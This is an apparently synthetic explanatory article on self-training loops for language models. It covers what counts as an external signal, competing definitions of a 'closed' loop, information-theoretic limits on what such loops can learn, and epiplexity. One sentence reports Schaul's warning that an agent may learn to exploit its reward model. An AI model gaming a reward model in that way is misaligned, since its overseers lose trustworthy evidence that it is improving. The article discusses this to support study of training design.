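# What counts as external signal when a language model trains on its own outputs

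## Self-training loops and the inputs that reach them

In a self-training loop, developers repeatedly update a language model on data or rewards derived from its own outputs. The model may invent the tasks, answer them, judge the answers, or do all three. Developers turned to such loops partly because problems with expert-written answers are slow and expensive to collect. The loops usually also contain things that people made, such as a programming language or a list of rules for rejecting bad tasks, though some developers describe them as "closed" or as training on "zero data". An external signal is anything outside the loop that shapes the model's update, so whether these human-made parts count depends on where one draws the loop's boundary.

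### Training and reward

A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, often billions of them. Pretraining is the first stage and usually the largest. Developers run the model over an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web, and change the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. For a passage $x$ followed by tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, the quantity to reduce is

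$$\sum_j -\ln \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gave to the true token, given everything before it; *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) sets out the objective in this form. A true token that the model rated at 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum and one it rated at 0.01 adds 4.6, so the bad misses dominate the correction.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Post-training covers everything after pretraining: imitating sample answers, tuning towards what people prefer, and reinforcement learning.

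In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes behaviour with higher rewards more likely. A language model's action is usually a whole response, which gets a single reward. The reward can come from a second network that imitates human preferences, or from a check. In Lambert's example of a check, the model is asked to add up the primes below 20. It writes out its working, and a short program extracts the final figure and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. Someone had to supply the question and the correct answer, but nobody had to write out the reasoning for the model to copy.

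Suppose a model answers one question eight times and gets it right three times, so that the average reward is 0.375. A common family of algorithms scores each attempt by subtracting that average from its reward, so a correct attempt gets +0.625 and a wrong one gets −0.375. The update then raises or lowers the probability of each attempt's tokens according to its score. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every score is zero and the question has no effect on the weights. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time. An older and cruder method, the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), discards the responses with zero reward and trains on the rest with the pretraining loss shown above. The model then learns to predict its own text, and only the reward determines which text it trains on.

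### One round of a loop

A self-training loop repeats four steps: propose a task, solve it, verify the answer, and update the weights. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls the roles in the first three steps proposer, solver and verifier. In the fullest version of the loop, one model plays all three roles, but many loops use something other than the model for part of the work. In mathematics and coding, a fixed program often verifies the answers. In open-ended work such as instruction following, the model may judge its own answers but take its prompts from a fixed set.

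Here is one round with a single task, modelled on a system that Zhao, Wu and colleagues describe in *Absolute Zero* (2025).

The training software prompts the model for a short Python program and an input. The model writes a function that takes a list of numbers and a limit $k$, and returns the length of the longest unbroken stretch with at most $k$ different values. It gives the list 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and $k = 2$ as the input. A code interpreter runs the function on this input and returns 4, because the first four entries contain only two different values and the fifth adds a third. The software stores the program, input and output together.

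In its new role, the model sees the program and the input but not the output, works through the code in writing, and predicts what the program will return. Suppose it makes eight attempts and predicts 4 in three of them. The interpreter compares each prediction with the stored output, and the model gets a reward of 1 for each match.

The proposer also gets a reward. It equals one minus the solver's success rate, here 5/8, but is zero if every attempt solves the task or none does. A task that the solver gets right once in eight tries therefore gets the highest reward, 0.875. The training code then adjusts the weights to make correct predictions and tasks of suitable difficulty more likely, and the next round begins. The proposer and solver share one set of weights, so an update that improves the solver also changes the proposer.

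Several parts of this round did not come from the model. People wrote the opening prompt, which says the program must give the same output every time, take at least one input, and be hard enough to need several steps of reasoning. People also compiled a list of forbidden modules (ready-made libraries of code), including those for random numbers and dates. Before the task was accepted, a check ran the program twice and would have rejected it if the two outputs had differed. At the very start of training, the loop also received a trivial starter program that returns its input.

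The interpreter computed the 4 by following the rules of a language the model did not design. The designers decided that tasks of medium or high difficulty should earn a reward, that eight attempts were enough to estimate difficulty, and that badly formatted answers should be penalized. They also chose how many rounds to run. The program in the example uses a sliding window, a textbook technique, and the model could write one on request because it had almost certainly seen many in pretraining. In this round, the model itself contributed only the text of one program, one input and eight predictions.

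### Eight kinds of input

Across different systems, the things that reach a loop from elsewhere fall into eight kinds. Seven are fairly visible.

- Game rules settle which moves are legal and who has won. A program that plays Go against itself generates all its own games, but the rules hold still while the player changes, and *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes them as "a stable external structure".
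- Code interpreters run a program and return its output. They can also score code that the model wrote, by running it on cases with known results.
- Proof checkers, such as Lean, accept a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms and rules. They settle validity, and leave open whether the theorem was worth proving.
- Simulators compute what would happen in some system if the learner acted on it. The standard exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart has equations that contain gravity, the mass of the cart and the length of the pole, so facts about the physical world reach the learner through it.
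- Prompt sets are collections of questions or instructions, with or without answers; even without answers, they decide what the model practises. They can be small: Self-Instruct, a method for generating training data, grew about 52,000 instructions from 175 seed tasks, as Han, Zhang and Yang report in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026).
- Hand-written filters reject or penalise some of what the model produces. The list of forbidden modules is one, and so is a rule that keeps only problems of a certain difficulty.
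- The pretrained prior is the knowledge and habits the model has before the loop starts. Liu and colleagues treat the pretrained weights as a single source of information on which the proposer, the solver and the verifier all draw.

The eighth kind is benchmark scores, which are easy to miss because they need not be part of the reward. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. Developers save copies of the model during training (checkpoints), test each copy, and keep the one that does best. They can choose settings and the stopping round the same way. The final model then depends on the benchmark, even though the training algorithm never uses it.

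Choosing one checkpoint out of 16 can pass on at most $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits about the test, far less information than a training corpus contains. But a project makes many such choices, and some of them matter a lot. Liu and colleagues point to two self-play systems whose performance peaked early and then declined. In a case like that, the choice of round can decide whether the loop looks like a success. Design decisions pass on information in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues tried an extra task type in which the solver predicted what kind of error a program would raise, and dropped it because it used more computing and brought no noticeable change in downstream performance.

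Selecting the highest-scoring checkpoint also selects partly for luck. Lambert cites a finding that post-training scores for reasoning models vary with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points even when the test set-up stays the same, so the best of many checkpoints will tend to look somewhat better than it is. He adds that outsiders cannot know which public benchmarks a company used to guide development and which it held out.

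Whether a score counts as an input depends on how it is used. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) defines a learning signal by "its position in the loop, not its modality". A score becomes part of the training if it is used to pick the checkpoint, but it is a measurement if developers read it once, after they have settled everything else.

### Three meanings of "closed"

A loop is closed if no external signal enters it once it has started. That makes the word relative to a boundary, and people who use it have at least three in mind. (Several papers give formal definitions, which differ further in the details.)

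The narrowest boundary contains only the weights. By this standard, the round with the Python program is open, because the interpreter supplies the correct answer every time. Nearly closing it would require removing the interpreter and using the model's own outputs to determine the correct answer, for instance by taking its most frequent answer out of eight. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* uses "closed" in roughly this sense, for loops whose targets, evaluators and evidence all come from one family of models with no independent signal of correctness. Even the voting loop is not strictly closed, because code outside the weights has to count the votes and apply the update.

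A looser boundary includes the weights and the fixed machinery (the interpreter, prompts, filters and reward rule as they stood at the start). Under this boundary, the Python loop is closed because no new data arrive while it runs. This seems to be what "zero data" usually means. Zhao and colleagues state that their model learns without external data, "aided by some environment", and the environment is the interpreter. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) similarly separates two phases. Its closed phase runs until an estimate of what the model can still learn from its own samples stays below a threshold for two rounds in a row. Training draws on a pool of outside samples only after that. The machinery must stay fixed for the loop to remain closed. If a developer looks at a benchmark after round 200 and rewrites a filter, outside information has entered the loop.

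The widest boundary encloses the whole project, including the designers and their choices. The rewritten filter then counts as internal, and only material the project did not already have, such as fresh measurements, counts as external. Hardly anyone would call a loop autonomous if the boundary had to be drawn that widely. *CARE* (2026) describes a loop for improving customer-service agents in which an outside frontier model diagnoses the agent's failures, engineers repair faulty components, and a person approves each new version. If the boundary includes all of them, most of the improvement is internal, apart from whatever the customers contribute. *CARE* draws a narrower boundary and calls its system "self-improving in its weights and training experience, not autonomous". It keeps the diagnosis outside the agent's model on the grounds that a model that diagnosed its own failures would reinforce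 its own errors.

### Where a gain comes from

Loops of this kind improve models. One of the models that Zhao and colleagues trained only on self-proposed code tasks raised its average score on mathematics benchmarks from 27.5 to 38.4 percent. It is harder to determine what such a gain consists of.

The ability that a model seems to gain in post-training may already have been in the base model. Lambert describes an "elicitation" view, in which the base model fixes most of the potential and post-training draws it out. He compares this to a Formula 1 team finding more speed during a season without changing the chassis. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose benchmark average rose from 35 to 48 in a new version that changed only the post-training. The result suggests that the ability was already there but doesn't settle much, because post-training usually adds new data. Lambert expects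 the view to hold for light post-training but to fit the compute-heavy recipes of frontier models less well.

The solver's gain might also have come from the Python interpreter. Every correct output the solver trained on followed from Python's rules, which were built into the interpreter before the first round.

People learn by thinking, which counts against both of these. Han and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which students who more often explained worked examples to themselves were better at solving later problems. The extra explanations contained no new observations, yet it would be odd to say that these students learned nothing. Similarly, in the Python example, the program and the input determined the answer 4, but the model still missed it five times out of eight. So when a self-training loop improves a model, is the gain new knowledge, or knowledge that was already in the model or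 its machinery?

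## Four published definitions of a closed loop

A gain from a self-training loop is new only relative to what the loop already contained, and at least four published definitions say where to draw that line. We can compare them on the round with the Python program, where a code interpreter's result determines which of the model's predictions earn a reward. Two of the definitions classify this loop as closed and two classify it as open.

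### Where the interpreter sits

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) defines a closed system as one with no inputs and no outputs. The system contains an agent, which learns and has its own inputs and outputs. An observer outside the system assesses the agent's performance. Since nothing enters the system, this assessment cannot reach the agent, which has to learn from substitutes inside the system that Schaul calls proxies, such as reward functions, critics and preference data.

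Schaul's definition rules out inputs to the whole system, not to the agent inside it. Schaul's example is a theorem-proving system that contains the proof checker Lean and a set of conjectures. An interpreter can be included in the same way, because the designers install it before the start and it needs no outside information to run. Schaul regards interpreters as useful mainly for efficiency, since an agent could in principle work through code by hand, much as people do mental arithmetic. The Python loop is therefore closed, regardless of what people built into it beforehand.

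Under this rule, a system is open if people rate the model's answers during training, because their ratings are inputs. It is closed if developers first train a reward model (a network that imitates such ratings) and then install it, even though the same people's opinions still shape every update. Schaul warns that the agent may learn to exploit the reward model, and that the reward model will be weak on answers unlike the ones it learned from. Schaul also argues that an agent in a closed system can still master any capability, provided that the feedback is informative and stays in line with the observer's aims, the agent's experience is broad enough, and there is enough computing power.

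Liu and colleagues instead call a loop self-evolving if it has no external labelled dataset, no teacher model and no reward model. They treat the proposer and the verifier as an internal environment, which gives the solver tasks and feedback. They place documents and interactive worlds in an external environment. The Python loop meets all three conditions, since nobody labelled the data, no stronger model taught the solver, and a fixed rule computes the reward. Liu and colleagues write that zero-data systems in general "use no external information".

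The interpreter has no clear place in this scheme. One could call it a very small interactive world, since the model submits a program and gets a response. Liu and colleagues mention rule-based verifiers mostly as a limit on scope, because loops that use them work only where a rule can check the answer. Liu and colleagues do not count what the rule contributes. Their checklist also allows new information into a self-evolving loop. For example, a model can read a new document, which adds outside information, and still train on questions and answers it wrote itself.

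*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) draws a similar line between teachers and rules. It studies a loop in which the only check on outputs is an exact interpreter for a small string-transformation language. The loop counts as teacher-free because no larger model's judgment enters it. This matters because a stronger teacher, unlike an interpreter, caps any apparent novelty at its own level, so an experimenter can't tell whether the loop produced the gain.

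Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, count the same interpreter as an external signal. They define an external signal $S$ as any random variable that influences which of the model's outputs training keeps or amplifies and that the model's current output distribution does not fully determine. The interpreter qualifies because its result separates the three correct predictions from the five wrong ones, and the program would return 4 whatever the model predicted. It qualifies even though the designers installed it before the first round. Li and colleagues list executable verifiers, environments, frozen judges and fixed references as examples. They call a pipeline information-open if $S$ carries information about the task to be learned, $X$, beyond what the training data $D$ contain, that is, if $I(X;S\mid D)>0$.

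*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, by Hector Zenil and two colleagues, gives the remaining definition, which distinguishes autonomy from "endogenisation". A system is autonomous to the extent that it runs without human labour, and endogenised to the extent that its targets, evaluators and evidence are all its own. An artificial scientist that reads its own instruments and runs its own experiments might need no people, but its claims would still be tested against the world. In the same way, the fixed rules of Go keep self-play from being closed. Zenil and colleagues say the same of code execution, so the Python loop is open under their definition. They describe such loops as externally evaluated.

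They have a mathematical reason for giving the evaluator this weight. When a successor $R$ is trained on unfiltered samples from a model $Q$, the expected loss is the entropy of $Q$, which training cannot change, plus a term that measures how far $R$ differs from $Q$. The loss is lowest when $R$ equals $Q$, so pure self-imitation can at best produce an exact copy. Any useful change in the successor comes from something other than imitation, which in the Python loop is the interpreter's result.

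The share of outside material in the training data is a poor guide to whether a loop is closed in this sense. Zenil and colleagues model each generation as a mixture of the current model and a fixed outside source. If the outside share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, both the share and the model's distance from the source shrink towards zero. After 99 rounds, the share is 1 percent, and 1 percent of the original distance remains. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they shrink too fast for the model to reach the source, and at least half of the original distance remains however long training continues. The share also doesn't measure the effect of a proof checker or an interpreter, which can reject a wrong answer without contributing any training examples.

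The table lists the four verdicts and adds a variant of the loop in which a frozen copy of the model replaces the interpreter as judge.

| Definition | A loop is closed when | Loop with the interpreter | Loop with a frozen copy as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaul | nothing enters the system while it runs | Closed | Closed |
| Liu and colleagues | it has no external labelled data, teacher or reward model (they say "self-evolving") | Self-evolving | Probably self-evolving, since the judge is no outside model |
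| Li and colleagues | no signal adds information about the task to the data | Open | Open, by their list of examples |
| Zenil and colleagues | targets, evaluators and evidence all come from one model family | Open | Closed |

Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Schaul and Liu et al. ask what a system can do when nothing more is supplied to it, whereas Li et al. and Zenil et al. ask whether anything independent of the current model can correct it. Both questions are reasonable, but a reader can't tell from the word "closed" alone which one an author means.

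*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves "closed loop" for systems that generate, validate and apply their own improvements without human review. By this definition, the interpreter doesn't affect whether the Python loop is closed. The loop is open if a person audits the results before anyone deploys the model. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) uses the control engineering definition, in which a loop is closed if feedback on the output returns to the system. That feedback may depend on outside information, from a verifier, a user or an experiment, for example. The Python loop is therefore closed under this second definition, because the interpreter returns feedback on the model's output.

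### The limit on what a loop can learn

The definition that Li and colleagues use comes with a formula, which makes it possible to check. The formula needs a measure of information. The entropy $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ in bits, and one yes/no question with even odds has an entropy of one bit. Mutual information is the amount by which learning something else reduces that uncertainty, and the conditional version counts only the reduction for someone who already has $D$:

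$$I(X;D)=H(X)-H(X\mid D),\qquad I(X;S\mid D)=H(X\mid D)-H(X\mid D,S).$$

Suppose that training turns the data $D$ into weights $Z$ and uses nothing else except random numbers unrelated to $X$. The weights can then depend on $X$ only by way of the data. The data processing inequality states that in such a case

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;D),$$

so no amount of processing can make the weights more informative about $X$ than the data were. To prove it, compare someone who has only the weights with someone who has the data as well. Extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average, so $H(X\mid D,Z)\le H(X\mid Z)$. But the weights reveal nothing more about $X$ to someone who has the data, so the left-hand side is simply $H(X\mid D)$. Therefore

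$$H(X\mid D)\le H(X\mid Z),$$

and subtracting each side from $H(X)$ gives the inequality.

Now let training also use a signal $S$, such as the interpreter's results. The same argument applies if one treats $D$ and $S$ together as the data, so $I(X;Z)\le I(X;D,S)$. Splitting the right-hand side into what $D$ supplies and what $S$ adds gives

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;D)+I(X;S\mid D).$$

Li and colleagues derive this bound, and a loop is information-open when the last term is above zero. The bound is only an upper limit, so an open loop can still get worse if, for instance, the reward is badly designed or the training is unstable. Random sampling does not raise the limit. In Li and colleagues' account, it produces a variety of candidates from which the signal can select.

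Zenil and colleagues state the inequality with fixed background information $B$ where Li and colleagues have $S$. The interpreter can be counted in $B$, as part of what the loop already had, or in $S$, as an outside signal, and the ceiling is the same number either way. The disagreement in the table is therefore partly about labels, and the label alone does not determine whether a gain is new.

Schaul's claim that a closed system can go "vastly beyond" its initial data or knowledge is compatible with this inequality, because the claim concerns performance at tasks, and a model can perform better by making more use of information it already has. The inequality doesn't account for the computation needed to use that information. If $D$ includes a full specification of Python, the interpreter therefore adds no information about what a deterministic program returns, even if the model often predicts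 the result incorrectly.

### A frozen copy of the model as judge

Anyone using the formula has to decide what $D$ contains, and frozen judges show how much the result depends on that decision. A frozen judge is a model that developers leave unchanged while the version in training keeps changing. Li and colleagues list frozen judges as external signals without saying where the judge came from. The hardest case is a judge that is an earlier copy of the same model.

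Suppose $X$, what there is to learn, consists of ten independent yes/no facts, each equally likely to be yes or no, so $X$ holds 10 bits. Eight of these facts can be learned from the data. An early version of the model learned all eight, and the developers saved a copy. After further training, the current model retains six.

For a single round, Li and colleagues replace the data with the current model $Z_t$, because the next model starts from there:

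$$I(X;Z_{t+1})\le I(X;Z_t)+I(X;S\mid Z_t).$$

The table applies this bound to several possible judges.

| Judge | Bits it adds to the current model | Bits it adds to the data | Most the next model can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Copy frozen today | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Copy frozen when the model knew eight facts | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Answer key to all ten facts | 4 | 2 | 10 |

The earlier copy can restore the two lost facts. For example, the current model answers at random about the seventh fact. The copy rejects "no" and accepts "yes", and training makes "yes" more likely until the model has recovered the fact. The data never revealed the ninth fact, but the copy may still judge it the same way each time because of some accident of its initial weights. Training then teaches the model to give the copy's answer, which is right half the time. The model's reward rises as it comes to agree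 with the copy, but its information about $X$ does not increase.

So a frozen copy is external to the current model but not to $D$. Li and colleagues treat these as two separate conditions. The copy meets their description of an external signal because the current output distribution does not determine its verdicts. But it fails their test for information-openness, $I(X;S\mid D)>0$, if $D$ includes everything the copy was trained on. Their claim can still hold if $D$ means something narrower, such as a small post-training dataset, because the copy then adds information from pretraining that the dataset lacks. The claim also holds for a frozen judge built from a different model with a different corpus, which may include the ninth fact.

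Li and colleagues mostly want a judge to be stable. They cite an agent system at Anthropic in which one agent proposes solutions and a separate, fixed agent evaluates them. This system did much better than a single agent that did both, which they take as confirmation that a fixed evaluator keeps a loop open. The result also fits the weaker reading, in which a stable judge helps a system use or recover what it already has without adding to it.

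Training can be stable even when the judge is imprecise. Li and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 responses against written rubrics (lists of requirements), 16 times each. All 16 runs agreed on every rubric for only 24 percent of the responses, yet training against this judge still gave good results on unfamiliar tasks. Their explanation is that random disagreements cancel out over many updates, whereas a consistent bias accumulates. The ninth fact is an example of consistent bias, and repeating the question to the frozen copy would not expose it.

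### How many bits a verdict carries

In the example with ten facts, each verdict from the answer key on an unknown fact is worth a full bit, because a guess has an even chance of being right. Verdicts on harder questions usually carry less. Suppose the solver gets a problem right once in 64 tries. An acceptance is then a surprise worth $-\log_2(1/64)=6$ bits. A rejection is what one would expect, and is worth only $-\log_2(63/64)\approx 0.023$ bits. The average check yields

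$$\tfrac{1}{64}\times 6+\tfrac{63}{64}\times 0.023\approx 0.12\ \text{bits}.$$

The same calculation gives 0.54 bits for a solver that is right one time in eight and 1 bit, the maximum for a pass/fail check, for one that is right half the time. The blog post *bits per sample* contrasts this with supervised learning, where the model sees the correct answer and gets the full 6 bits every time.

If developers keep only the accepted responses, each becomes 64 times as probable in the new training set as it was in the model's own output. Zenil and colleagues measure this shift by the average logarithm of that ratio, which is again 6 bits. They stress that it measures only how far selection has moved the training distribution, not quality.

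The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) interprets these figures pessimistically. A reasoning model may write over 10,000 tokens before it learns whether it succeeded, so it gets less than 0.0001 bits per token, against roughly 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. The article acknowledges that this compares upper limits and that bits differ in value, since a verdict on the model's own task is nearly always useful, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment seldom is. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, starts from that caveat. It suggests that so few bits achieve so much because all the bits in reinforcement learning concern the task, whereas most of the bits in pretraining go toward predicting incidental tokens.

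The count seems to track how quickly a model learns. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that aims to push success rates towards one half. On tasks the model mostly fails, new attempts start partway through one of its successful attempts, and on tasks it mostly passes, they start partway through a failed one. In software-engineering training, this matched the ordinary method's best scores 2.01 times as fast with a 14-billion-parameter model and 1.55 times as fast with a 32-billion-parameter one. Part of the speedup came from not regenerating the replayed steps. But the method also needed fewer training steps with the same problems and pass/fail check, so more informative verdicts probably explain most of the speedup.

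Li and colleagues calculate the value of a verdict $S$ as $I(Y;S\mid Q)$, where $Q$ is the question and $Y$ is the model's output. When a fixed rule computes the verdict from the output, this equals the verdict's entropy, $H(S\mid Q)$, which depends only on how often the model passes and so doesn't measure knowledge of the world. For example, the primes below 20 add up to 77, but suppose the answer key wrongly lists 75. A solver that answers 75 once in 64 tries gets 6 bits from that acceptance and 0.12 bits from the average check. It would get the same from a correct key if it passed equally often, but here the verdicts push it towards the wrong answer.

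A correct check can also give information that is irrelevant to the task. Suppose the solver always answers 77 but phrases it in 64 equally likely ways, and the check accepts only one phrasing. Again one try in 64 passes and the average verdict carries 0.12 bits, but all of it is about phrasing. Li and colleagues prove that the information in any signal splits into a part about distinctions that matter for the task and a part about differences between equally good answers. Here the first part is zero. A check that accepted every phrasing of 77 would carry no information at all, because this solver would always pass.

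The two kinds of information, $I(Y;S\mid Q)$ and $I(X;S\mid D)$, can coincide. Suppose the answer key is right, and someone with all the data would still give an answer only a 1-in-64 chance of being correct. Checking that answer then yields 0.12 bits about the truth as well. The two differ when the key is wrong, and also when the data already settle the answer but the model has failed to work it out. The verdict can then be very improbable under the model and still add no information about the truth beyond $D$.

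### When a benchmark opens the loop

Schaul's observer stays outside the system only while nobody acts on what the observer finds. The observer may watch the agent at work, or clone it and test the clone on tasks of the observer's choosing. The original learns nothing from these tests, but if a developer uses the clone's score to pick a checkpoint, the loop is open. Schaul expects anyone building a very capable system to keep checking and adjusting it during training, which he describes as a departure from the closed-system assumption.

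A set of test questions can also be part of the system from the start. Schaul suggests that a validation set, standing in for the tasks the observer cares about, could guide what the agent practises. The loop then remains closed by his definition, but a high score on this proxy is weaker evidence that the agent has improved by the observer's standard.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* reports a 15-round run of R-Zero, a system in which one model writes questions and another model's most frequent answer to each question serves as the label. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked at round 4 and was declining from round 9. To decide when to stop without held-out questions, the researchers fit a small language model to each round's data and measure how much worse it predicts the next round's data. This measure needs no outside answers, and it reached zero at round 3. A stopping rule based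 on it would have ended training near the peak, but the researchers still had to choose the threshold, and they judged the rule by held-out accuracy.

Repeated use of a benchmark has a statistical cost as well. According to *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), analysts who let each new test depend on the results of earlier ones can easily overfit to the test set. One way to limit the damage is to count the bits that the results pass on. Take a benchmark of 1,000 questions drawn at random from some larger population. For a model that the developer fixed in advance, there is at most a 5 percent chance that the score exceeds its true accuracy by more than 3.9 points. If the developer instead consults the benchmark after each of 15 rounds and makes one yes/no decision each time, the result is one of at most $2^{15}=32{,}768$ possible models. The margin that covers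 all of them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)+15\ln 2}{2\times 1000}}\approx 0.082,$$

or 8.2 points. That is a worst case, and the 2015 paper also includes a method for answering many such queries while provably avoiding overfitting. The method limits what leaks out of the test set, but by Schaul's definition the loop is open as soon as one of the answers changes the training.

The Python loop had an input of this kind between runs, when Zhao and colleagues dropped the error-prediction task. No score entered any single run through that decision, so each run can still be closed in Schaul's sense, but the sequence of runs that led to the final design was open.

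## What computation can add when no new data arrive

The model in the Python loop can get better at predicting what programs return even if the loop runs for a thousand rounds with no facts beyond those its designers built in at the start. The data processing inequality is consistent with this improvement but leaves open what the model has gained. Several researchers have tried to answer that question with measures of information that depend on the learner's computing power.

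### The AlphaZero puzzle

Google DeepMind trained its program AlphaZero to play chess and other board games by having it play against itself. It received the rules but no human games. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asks where the information in the trained network came from. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and the training algorithm is also a short program, yet the network has tens of millions of parameters and plays better than any human.

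Training added almost no information by either of the two standard measures. One of them, Shannon entropy, measures uncertainty. If a known rule $f$ turns $X$ into $Y$, anyone who has $X$ and can apply the rule has no uncertainty about $Y$, so $H(Y\mid X)=0$. The rules of chess determine the best moves in every position, so a player with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from a list of best moves. Such a player would not need a network either, because a short program called minimax could find the best move by examining every continuation to the end of the game, assuming that the opponent also plays perfectly. The time minimax needs grows exponentially with the size of the board.

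The other measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints an object. Applying a rule $f$ to an object $x$ can raise its complexity by little more than the length of the rule:

$$K(f(x))\le K(x)+K(f)+c.$$

Suppose a network has 20 million parameters of 16 bits each, or 40 megabytes, and that the rules, the training code and the random seed take up 50 kilobytes. Running the code reproduces the network, so the network's complexity is at most about 50 kilobytes. But running it takes thousands of hours on specialised chips, so someone with the 50 kilobytes and no chips cannot obtain the network. Neither the network's size nor its complexity reflects the computation needed.

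The Python loop is a small example of the same gap. Its output, 4, has zero entropy for an observer who can run the program, but it gave $-\log_2(3/8)\approx 1.4$ bits of information to a model that had assigned it a probability of 3/8.

### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues resolve the puzzle by limiting the observer's computing time. Take data $X$, treated as a random variable, and consider every program $P$ that can both generate samples and compute the probability of a given sample within $T$ steps. The best of these programs gives the shortest total description of the data:

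$$P^{*}=\underset{P\in\mathcal P_T}{\arg\min}\;\Big\{|P|+\mathbb E\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to spell out the data for someone who already has the program. The two terms separate structure from noise:

$$S_T(X)=|P^{*}|,\qquad H_T(X)=\mathbb E\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P^{*}(X)}\big].$$

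$S_T$ is the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), the structure that an observer with time $T$ can extract and store. $H_T$ is the time-bounded entropy, everything that still looks random to that observer.

Suppose the data are a million bits long and three programs meet the time limit. A 100-bit program models every bit as a coin toss, so all 1,000,000 bits must still be encoded. A 20,000-bit program that stores some recurring patterns reduces this to 600,000 bits, and a 500,000-bit program that stores many more reduces it to 550,000. Including the programs themselves, the totals are 1,000,100, 620,000 and 1,050,000 bits. The 20,000-bit program gives the smallest total, so the data have an epiplexity of 20,000 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 600,000 bits.

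Now suppose that a 300-bit program produced the data but takes far longer to run than the time limit allows. If the limit rises enough, that program becomes the best one. Epiplexity then drops to 300 bits, and time-bounded entropy drops to zero because the program reproduces the data exactly. The data are the same in both cases.

Computation can also produce bits that nobody can learn from. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Cryptographers believe such generators exist, but nobody has proved it. Finzi and colleagues show that for an observer limited to fast programs, the string's time-bounded entropy is nearly its full length, even though its Shannon entropy is only that of the seed. Its epiplexity stays close to a small constant, so the generator has created a great deal of apparent randomness but no structure.

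Their theorem about structure is much weaker. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, there are data sources whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. For a million bits, that logarithm is about 20. The proof is a counting argument that doesn't identify any such source, so the claim that simple rules can produce a lot of learnable structure depends on experiments.

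### Three rules for a row of cells

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks of many sizes and treated each one as a candidate. They measured a network's length by the bits needed to steer its training, because counting its weights would overstate the length. For the same reason, AlphaZero's parameter count is not its epiplexity. A teacher network trains on the real data, and a student network learns from samples that the teacher generates. Transmitting a sample takes almost no bits if the student's predictions already match the teacher's, and more if they don't. The total number of bits over the whole run is the estimated length of the student. A cruder estimate, the area between the training loss curve and its final level, is usually several times larger, but the two estimates correlate well across datasets.

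One of Finzi and colleagues' test cases was the elementary cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods, so there are $2^8=256$ possible rules. The researchers trained language models to predict the row 48 steps after a 64-cell starting row, and measured the information in 100 million tokens of these later rows. The starting row and the rule determine the later row, so its Shannon entropy given them is always zero.

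| Rule | A cell becomes 1 when | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | its left neighbour is 0 | Low | Low | Falls fast, then levels off |
| 30 | either its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of itself and its right neighbour is 1, but not both | Maximal | Almost none | Makes no progress |
| 54 | either it is 1, or at least one neighbour is 1, but not both | Medium | High | Keeps falling slowly with more compute |

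Rule 15 inverts every cell in a row and moves the row one place to the right. If the ends of the row join up, the inversions cancel out over 48 steps and leave only a shift of 48 places, which a model learns quickly. Rule 30 is chaotic, and the models learned no shortcut. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and change when they collide. A model that learns these patterns can predict part of the result without simulating every step.

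The three programs are almost the same length and use the same amount of computation to generate their data, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn. A loop that writes its own tasks can therefore generate them indefinitely without producing anything learnable. Liu and colleagues start from this observation in their work on self-play, where reworking a fixed set of weights adds no Shannon information but can make what looked like noise learnable.

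A second experiment with rule 54 showed the same sudden drop in epiplexity as the million-bit example. Some models predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly, and others wrote out every fourth row on the way. With little compute, the direct models did better, and their epiplexity rose as compute increased. Past a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step models did better and epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because these models had learned the short rule and were applying it repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues regard this as unusual. For natural data, they expect more compute to reveal more structure, because any short program behind the data would take far too long to run.

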